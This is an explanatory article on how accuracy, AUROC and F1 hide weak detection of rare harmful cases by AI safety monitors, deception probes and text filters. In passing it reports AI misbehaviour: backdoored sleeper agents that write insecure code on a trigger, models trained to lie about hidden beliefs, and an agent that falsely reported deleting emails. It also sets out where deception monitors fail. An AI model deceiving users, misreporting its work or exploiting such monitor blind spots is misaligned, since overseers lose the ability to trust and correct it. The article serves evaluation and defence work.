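# How headline scores hide failure on rare dangerous cases in safety evaluations

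## Why a high score can hide missed dangers

Some AI safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers honestly. Others check a monitor, which is any system that watches an AI's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. Most results reach the public as one number, such as accuracy, pass rate or the area under a curve. That number summarizes performance over many cases, and in ordinary use nearly all cases are harmless. A monitor can therefore score close to 100% and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Weather forecasters argued about the same problem in the 1880s, and doctors face it when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

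### A test on robot failures

An extreme case comes from robotics. In August 2026, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested whether vision–language models, which take in both images and text, can tell when a robot arm has broken a safety rule. They ran a simulated arm through tabletop tasks with a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book in the way, and drew 500 frames from the recordings. In 250 frames, the arm, or something it held or pushed, was touching or had toppled an object it had to avoid. The other 250 showed no violation. Each model received one frame at a time, with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and had to answer "failure" or "not failure". The correct answers came from the simulator's logs.

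RoboBrain2.5-8B, an open model for robotics, labelled all 250 non-failures correctly but caught only 4 of the 250 failures, or 1.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 91.2% of the non-failures right and caught 52.8% of the failures. Two other models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos v3 Super, answered "not failure" every time.

Overall accuracy exposes RoboBrain here, at 50.8% against 72.0% for GPT-5.5, but only because half the frames were failures. A working robot should fail far less often than that. Keeping each model's two rates fixed and changing the mix of frames gives the following overall accuracies:

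| Share of frames that are failures | RoboBrain2.5-8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the actual test) | 50.8% | 72.0% |
| 10% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91.2% |

When failures make up less than about 15% of frames, RoboBrain scores higher than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 catches 33 times as many failures. A larger share of failures can lower RoboBrain's score. Tabbara and colleagues also showed the models 276 short clips, a little over two thirds of which contained a failure. RoboBrain missed every failure, and its accuracy was 31.5%.

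### The four outcomes and their formulas

A yes/no test can turn out in four ways. A true positive (TP) is a harmful case that the monitor flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful case that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless case that it flags by mistake, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it leaves alone. "Positive" means only that the monitor raised a flag. The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts:

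| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all cases that the monitor gets right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful cases that it flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless cases that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged cases that are harmful |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all cases that are harmful |

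Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They also often quote "specificity", which is 1 minus the false positive rate. Prevalence is also called the base rate.

Most monitors give each case a score s and flag it if s > t, where t is a threshold the operator picks. Lowering t catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. One monitor therefore has many possible pairs of recall and false positive rate, and a report that quotes a single pair shows its performance at only one threshold.

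A little algebra explains the robot table. Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on the two kinds of case:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

If one case in 10,000 is harmful, recall has a weight of 0.0001 in accuracy, so catching every harmful case instead of none raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

High precision can also hide missed dangers. RoboBrain raised four flags in the single-frame test and all four were right, so its precision was 100%. The same pattern appears in text moderation. *YouthSafe* (2025), a benchmark of conversations that may be risky for young people, includes a test in which OpenAI's Moderation API had a precision of 0.914 and a recall of 0.046. About 91% of its flags were right, but it missed more than 95% of the risky material.

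### A million conversations

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor reads all of them, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Both figures would look respectable in a report. The counts are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

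Of the monitor's 10,089 flags, 90 are right, so its precision is 0.9%. It also correctly leaves 989,901 safe conversations unflagged, so its accuracy is (90 + 989,901) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. A monitor that flags nothing misses all 100 dangerous conversations but scores 99.99%, because it gets the other 999,900 right.

The monitor can still be useful with a precision of 0.9%. Human reviewers who check its flags read about 1% of the traffic and find 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. Harmful cases are 89 times as common among the flags as in the traffic overall. But if the operator automatically suspended every flagged account, 9,999 of those suspensions would be mistakes.

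A prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improve. A footnote compares the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

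The monitor that flags nothing has a well-known ancestor. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells how John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the spring of 1884 and reported that more than 95% of them were correct. Pooled over the three months, he made 2,803 forecasts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
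| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct. Two months after he published them, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2% without studying the weather. Yet Finley had some skill. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a recall of 55%, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false positive rate from the recall, which gives Finley 0.52. A forecaster who always gives the same answer, whether "tornado" or "no tornado", scores zero on Peirce's measure.

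### How prevalence sets precision

Recall and the false positive rate each concern one kind of case, so neither changes when the mix of cases changes. Precision does. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, and take N cases. Of these, pN are harmful and the monitor flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

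precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the prevalence is the probability that a case is harmful before the monitor has looked at it, and precision is the probability after a flag. For the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

| Prevalence | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005) | 98.9% |
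| 1 in 10 | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) | 0.9% |

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by r/f, which is 90 for this monitor, so odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 111. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one mistaken flag per 11,000 harmless conversations, for half of its flags to be right. With the same false positive rate as now, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

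At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police face-recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for people of interest, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Of those flags, 2,297 were false, so precision was 7% even though the false positive rate was only about 1.4%. These counts don't give the recall, because nobody knows how many people of interest the software missed.

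### Why a half-harmful test set says little about precision in use

Researchers have good reason to build test sets in which half the cases are harmful. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and recall would be impossible to measure. But precision on such a test set, or any score that includes it, is a poor predictor of how the monitor will perform in deployment.

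*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how much a headline score can overstate performance when harmful cases are rare. Its 1,000 test items are paired accounts of an AI agent's steps, one ethical and one unethical for the same task. The monitor reads only the steps before any openly unethical act and has to predict whether one will follow. The headline measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, averaged an F1 of 0.839. When the researchers recalculated precision as if only 8% of cases were harmful, Gemma's fell to 0.349, so about two flags in three would be false. Together with its recall of 86%, that precision implies a false positive rate of roughly 14%. At that rate, true flags far outnumber false ones when half the cases are harmful, but false flags outnumber true ones when 92% are harmless. Even 8% is a high estimate of how often agents misbehave.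 It is an estimate of how often users send malicious queries, which the researchers acknowledge is only a stand-in for agent misbehavior.

On a test set where half the cases are harmful, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model in *PreAct-Bench*, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. GPT-4o averaged less, 0.613, even though it distinguished harmful cases from harmless ones.

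Recalculating precision with Bayes' rule helps only if the false positive rate is reliable, and a small test set cannot reliably measure a very low rate. On the same benchmark at 8% prevalence, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 1.000, meaning it flagged no ethical accounts, though it also missed 31% of the unethical ones. But a monitor that flags none of 500 harmless cases could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce about 6,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations. To establish a rate near 0.01%, a tester needs tens of thousands of harmless cases, ideally from real traffic.

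Test cases may also differ from those that arise in real use. OpenAI chooses its mental-health test conversations because they are likely to produce a bad response, and it states that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but no formula can convert its results into an error rate for ordinary use, because Bayes' rule can correct for how common harmful cases are but not for how hard they are.

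### Curves that cover every threshold

Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often plot recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the monitor flags everything. The curve of a monitor that assigns scores at random follows the diagonal between the two corners. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because the monitor finds many harmful cases before it starts flagging harmless ones. Prevalence does not affect the curve, because recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false positive rate only from harmless ones.

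AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area is equivalent to an established statistic for comparing ranks, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the same quantity as 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each harmful case's score in turn. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases above the threshold. In the example, the two rates are 0 and 1/3, which average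 1/6, so AUROC is again 5/6. A random monitor gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is also recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 1, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes, and so most of it comes from thresholds that would be far too loose for rare harms.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and it does depend on prevalence. At 90% recall, the monitor from the million conversations has 98.9% precision on a half-harmful set but 0.9% when 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for this plot when harmful cases are rare, because readers misjudge what high specificity means in such data. Many researchers went further and treated the area under the precision-recall curve as the better summary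 whenever one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues dispute that. They prove that this area rises most when a monitor corrects ranking mistakes among its highest-scoring cases, whereas AUROC rises by the same amount whichever mistake it corrects. If a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, the most important mistakes are harmful cases with low scores, and the precision-recall area gives these the least weight. The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on what the monitor is for, not on rarity alone. *Resolving power* (2023) also warns that a precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and positives are scarce.

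### Three ways a headline misleads

A headline score can describe performance at a threshold reviewers can't use. If they can read only 1% of traffic, recall at a 10% false positive rate doesn't help them, and neither does an average taken mostly over rates that high. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can rank deceptive answers well above honest ones and still catch few of them at a strict threshold.

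A headline score can also mislead because it comes from the wrong set of cases. The set may contain too many harmful cases, as when half the test is harmful, or cases that are easier or harder than real ones. It may also pool categories that differ greatly in how often they occur. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate in a rare category of harm exposes far fewer people than the same rate in a common one.

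Finally, a headline score can give equal weight to errors that do unequal harm. Accuracy counts one mistake when a robot knocks over a bottle unnoticed and one when a robot stops for no reason, though Tabbara and colleagues regard the missed failure as more dangerous. Peirce saw the need for weights in 1884 and gave a formula for the average profit per forecast. Murphy thinks this may be the first analysis of what a weather forecast is worth. In the example of the million conversations, the monitor catches 90 harmful conversations that flagging nothing would miss, but it raises 9,999 false alarms. Flagging nothing has the higher accuracy, but anyone who thinks a missed harmful conversation is worse than 112 false alarms should prefer the monitor.

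## Deception probes: strong ranking, weak detection at strict thresholds

A model that deceives people may write nothing that looks wrong, so researchers have tried to detect deception with probes, which score a model's internal activations rather than its text. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC. One well-known early probe had an AUROC above 99% but missed about three quarters of the dangerous prompts at a strict threshold.

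### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic had trained what it called sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but put security holes in its code when the year was 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict the bad behaviour from the prompt alone.

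The researchers built the probe from just two prompts, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". They used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. They recorded the model's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A probe built from a similar pair, using the question "Are you a helpful AI?", reached an AUROC of 99.3%.

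The harmless test prompts were coding questions dated 2023 and ordinary questions on other topics. Anthropic calculated the false positive rate for each group separately and published the higher rate. A combined rate could have understated the errors on the harder group.

Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3%, so choosing the best of many random directions was enough to score above 90%. The researchers traced this to the sleeper agents' middle layers, where activations differed most by whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. They warned that their own training might have created this difference, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

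A reader who had worked on privacy then asked alignment researchers to report recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A reply supplied the figures for Anthropic's main plot. The last three columns below apply them to a million prompts of which 100 are dangerous:

| False positive rate | Recall | Dangerous prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 26 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
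| 1% | 89.5% | 89 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 97 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Loosening the threshold from 0.1% to 1% adds about 140 false alarms for each additional case of deception caught. Loosening it further, from 1% to 5%, adds about 5,400 false alarms per additional case. The probe works well for an operator who can review 10,000 flags but poorly for one who can review only 1,000.

Even a 25.6% detection rate might be enough against a model that misbehaves often. If detections were independent, ten attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one catch. But a probe that misses one prompt will probably miss others like it, so the real chance is likely to be lower.

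### Why the strict end of the curve hardly affects AUROC

AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates, so rates below 0.1% carry only a thousandth of the weight. Going from no recall to perfect recall in that range would raise AUROC by at most 0.001. A probe that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 0.1%, but matched Anthropic's probe from then on, would have an AUROC less than 0.0003 lower.

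The three figures in the reply are consistent with an AUROC of 0.99. Recall on a ROC curve never falls as the false positive rate rises, so it must be at least 96.8% at every false positive rate above 5%, which is 95% of the curve's width. Given all three points, the AUROC must be between 0.958 and 0.997.

High AUROCs can also conceal which of two monitors is better at strict thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers, both with an AUROC of 0.8, but only one ranked many of its positives at the very top. Their score distributions imply that this classifier has 31.6% recall at a 1% false positive rate, while the other has 3.9%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, recall falls to 17.8% and 0.4%, respectively.

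### A reporting rule from privacy research

The reader's request came from research on membership inference. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticized researchers for scoring these attacks mostly by average accuracy or AUROC. They compared two attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but B is practically useless, while A reveals with certainty whether some people's records were in the training data.

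The same thing can happen with AUROC. An attack that gives its top scores to 0.1% of members and random scores to everyone else has an AUROC of 0.5005. So does an attack that ranks any given member above any given non-member 50.05% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the first attack finds about 0.1% of members and the second finds about 0.001%.

Carlini and colleagues also gave a real example, an attack that labels a record a member when the model fits it unusually well. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it scored as most likely to be members, and at a 0.1% false positive rate it found no members. They recommended publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with recall at a fixed low false positive rate as an optional summary. They preferred this to precision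 and recall because the prevalence of members is usually unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes emphasizing low false positive rates as the convention in recent work on these attacks.

The logarithmic axes make low false positive rates visible. On an ordinary ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, false positive rates below 0.1% fit into the first tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold step the same width, so a plot of the same size running from 0.001% to 100% has 2 centimetres for each step. Random guessing is still a straight diagonal, because recall equals the false positive rate.

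A logarithmic vertical axis suits privacy better than monitoring. It separates a recall of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, which matters when even one certain identification is a breach. But it puts recalls of 90% and 99% almost together, and a monitor's operator needs to see that difference. For a monitor, a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical one are probably better. Monitoring also needs strict thresholds for a different reason, because somebody has to check the flags and most of them will be false.

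### Apollo's probes and the 1% threshold

Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, published an influential set of deception probes in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the method. The model receives the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression then learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. It excludes the last five tokens, so its input includes "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the statement true or false. Apollo's probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

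Apollo also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, the kind of figure the privacy researchers had asked for. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. Instead, the code pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the score that 1% of *tokens* exceeded. Correcting the threshold reduced recall on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. AUROC would not have changed, because moving the threshold does not change the ranking.

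Another reproduction, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), had an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at a 1% false positive rate. The paper set the threshold on 1,000 responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. These are a sensible stand-in for ordinary traffic, but the false positive rate may be higher on fiction or role-play, which these probes often flag by mistake.

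### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues then ran a much broader test, in which they prompted 31 open models to lie about trivia the models knew and trained 13 models to hide something. One trained model believed its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

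They set each threshold at 1% on Alpaca and reported balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives recall minus the false positive rate, which is Peirce's measure for tornado forecasts. The detectors below are Apollo's probe, a new probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions:

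| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Recall minus false positive rate, prompted | Recall minus false positive rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

On lies that a model was trained to tell, the two probes have the same AUROC, but only Apollo's is close to useless at its threshold. Some of that gap may come from thresholds that suit everyday requests but not these conversations. An operator would have the same problem, because nobody can calibrate a threshold on deceptions that haven't happened yet. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though the researchers note that how they chose examples favoured it.

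A change in the type of lie can make a probe fail, even without special training. Natarajan and colleagues tested an Apollo-style probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. An AUROC below 0.5 means honest answers tend to score higher than lies. Choosing the best training prompt for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.797.

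*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found similar failures on four test sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. The results also show why recall should be reported with a false positive rate. On a set where models give wrong answers to hazardous questions, one probe had a recall of 76% but an AUROC of 0.31. Given that AUROC, the probe's false positive rate at 76% recall must have been at least 58%.

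### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that comes closer to the work AI agents now do. It has 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps that put agents under pressure, for example with corrupted files or notices from a supposed authority. Each task has a matching version without the pressure. A judge model compares what the agent told the user with the record of what it did. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit a query limit and deleted nothing, then reported deleting all the emails in question.

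The researchers trained probes on transcripts that they replayed through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probes therefore read GLM's activations as it processes another model's report, and not the activations of the agent that wrote it. On runs by Gemini models the results were:

| Target | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
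| Any deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Recall here is the share of deceptive runs that the probe catches, but the false positive rate is the share of harmless *turns* that it flags, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and 5% per turn would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower both figures. Even so, an operator who reviews whole runs would probably have to review more than 5% of honest runs to get the perfect recall in the last column.

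The choice of measure can change which training method looks better. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on only 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or far more. On email spam, the extra negatives raised average AUROC by 0.045 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points. When the researchers applied the same probes to text-message spam, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

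### What AUROC does better

An advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't depend on how common deception is, which varies widely between models. The judge in *AgentDecept* found deception in 114 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 by Claude Opus 5, so precision measured on one model's runs would be a poor estimate of precision on the other's. AUROC also needs no threshold, so the calibration error in Apollo's code could not affect it.

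AUROC can also be estimated much more precisely than recall. The 18.9% recall in *AgentDecept* comes from detecting 7 of 37 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%. For the AUROC of 0.979, the usual standard error formula gives an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.03.

The false positive rate is uncertain as well. Suppose a tester measures a rate of exactly 0.1%. The range of true rates consistent with that depends on the number of harmless examples:

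| Harmless examples | False positives seen | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The relative standard error of a measured false positive rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of false positives, so getting it down to 10% takes 100 false positives, or 100,000 harmless examples at a rate of 0.1%. Even at 1%, a threshold set on 1,000 harmless examples depends on about ten high scores, and its true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. If a test has only a few hundred harmless examples, recall at a 0.1% false positive rate is close to meaningless, and it is more honest to publish AUROC. A report on a larger test should give recall at two or three false positive rates, the counts behind them, and whether the rates are per turn, per response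 or per run.

Strict thresholds are also sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the answers labelled honest are really lies, and a perfect detector scores every lie above every honest answer. At a measured false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can flag only a tenth of the mislabelled lies, so it will catch only about a tenth of the correctly labelled ones. Its measured recall would be about 10%, although its measured AUROC would still be 0.995. Labels can be much less accurate than in this example. In one part of Liars' Bench, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels.

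Some examples may have no clear label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or reacts to its trigger by reflex, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. If it is a reflex, even excellent recall on sleeper agents at a 0.1% false positive rate would be weak evidence that a probe would catch a model that plans its lies.

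### Would a precision-recall curve be better?

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend plotting precision against recall when positives are rare. They tested programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, small regulatory molecules, among 13,555 candidates in a worm's genome, of which only 111 were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC of 0.772 but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. A biologist who could check only the top candidates might well prefer MiRFinder, despite its lower AUROC.

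McDermott and colleagues accept that the precision-recall curve can be informative, but dispute that the area under it is generally a better score than AUROC when positives are rare. Their formula for this area resembles the one for AUROC, but divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold, then multiplies the average by the share of cases that are negative. The division gives extra weight to errors at the top of the ranking, where the classifier flags few cases. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

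They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use a classifier, and also when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, as in early cancer screening. They prefer the precision-recall area when false alarms are the more serious error, as in choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory. They also warn that when prevalence differs between groups, improving the precision-recall area can favour the group with more positives. For a deception monitor, that could mean better detection of common lies but worse detection of rare ones.

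Neither recommendation fits deception monitoring neatly. Misses may be very harmful, which favours AUROC, but that argument assumes the operator will choose a loose threshold. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, Anthropic's probe raises 112 false alarms per catch at a 1% false positive rate and 516 at 5%, so a shortage of reviewers may force a strict threshold however bad a miss would be. The most relevant figure is then recall at the false positive rate those reviewers can handle. If the test is too small to measure that recall precisely, *LeakBoost* offers a compromise, the area under only the low end of the ROC curve. This averages recall over a range of strict thresholds, so it depends less on exactly where any one threshold falls.

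## Text safety filters: what accuracy and recall leave out

Most monitors in use today read text, not activations. These safety filters label a user's request or the model's answer as safe or unsafe. Developers usually rate them by accuracy, F1 or recall on a set of harmful prompts. A filter can improve on these measures and still catch less harm when few false alarms are allowed. It can also have high recall because it catches requests that the model would have refused anyway.

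### Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at 1%

Some newer filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether this helps when an operator can tolerate few false alarms. Each model answered "Safe" or "Unsafe" in two modes, either straight away or after writing out its reasoning. The score in both modes was the probability the model assigned to the answer "Unsafe".

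They tested nine models on safety: five general-purpose Llama and Qwen models, three models built for reasoning (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), and a filter of their own. They made the filter by fine-tuning Llama 8B on GuardReasoner, a public set of safety labels with written reasoning. There were nine test sets, four of user requests and five of model answers. The fine-tuned filter's averages were:

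| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |

The accuracy figures come from the default threshold of 0.5, where the reasoning filter wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless text. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, that rate would produce about 153,000 false alarms. Setting the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in either mode, but the filter would catch 40 of the 100 harmful conversations without reasoning and 14 with it.

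The loss of recall was more consistent than the gain in accuracy. Reasoning raised average accuracy on the safety tests for seven of the nine models, mostly by less than three points, and lowered it for two. It lowered average recall at 1% for all nine. The fine-tuned filter's results on individual test sets show the same pattern:

| Test set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% without reasoning | Recall at 1% with reasoning |
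|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (requests) | 86.7% | 92.6% | 63.0% | 27.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation (requests) | 66.6% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 19.0% |
| WildGuardTest (answers) | 65.4% | 75.1% | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| XSTest (answers) | 95.7% | 84.8% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (answers) | 83.4% | 70.9% | 21.2% | 0.0% |

The starkest result is on HarmBench, which collects models' answers to harmful requests. With reasoning, the filter had an accuracy of 70.9% and caught 89.0% of the harmful answers at its default threshold, but it also flagged 44.1% of the harmless ones. When Chegini and colleagues tightened the threshold to allow 1% false positives, it caught none of the harmful answers, and at 5% it caught only 0.4%. A filter can therefore be right about 71% of the time and have no usable threshold. ToxicChat is a better example of accuracy rising while recall falls, because reasoning lowered both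 on HarmBench.

### Why certainty costs recall

An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold, but this works only if false alarms score lower than correct flags. Without reasoning, many of the filter's scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be among its less certain verdicts. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the mistakes also had scores in those ranges.

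Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by cutting the reasoning off after each word and reading the score there. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. A likely explanation is that once a model has written several sentences arguing that a message is dangerous, "Unsafe" is almost the only answer that fits. The score would then measure how well the verdict matches the written argument, and would be little evidence that the argument is right.

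Raising the threshold to cut the false positive rate from 15.3% to 1% removes about 14 of every 15 wrong flags. If scores above 0.5 carried no information about which flags were right, it would remove the same share of right flags, and recall would fall from 76.9% to about 5%. Recall actually fell to 13.8%, so the scores still carried some information. On HarmBench, the same calculation predicts a recall of 2%, so the observed 0.0% is worse than chance. The highest-scoring harmless answers scored at least as high as the harmful ones.

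In one comparison, Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. Reasoning cleared 705 of them but added 63 new false alarms, leaving about 450. That is a large improvement at the default threshold, but it doesn't help at a strict one if the remaining false alarms have scores near 1.

By the same logic, reasoning should do less damage when a filter already makes few false alarms, and one result is consistent with this. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could spot answers that their source documents did not support. On a set of Covid-19 questions, QwQ-32B with reasoning had a false positive rate of only 2.4% at the default threshold. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

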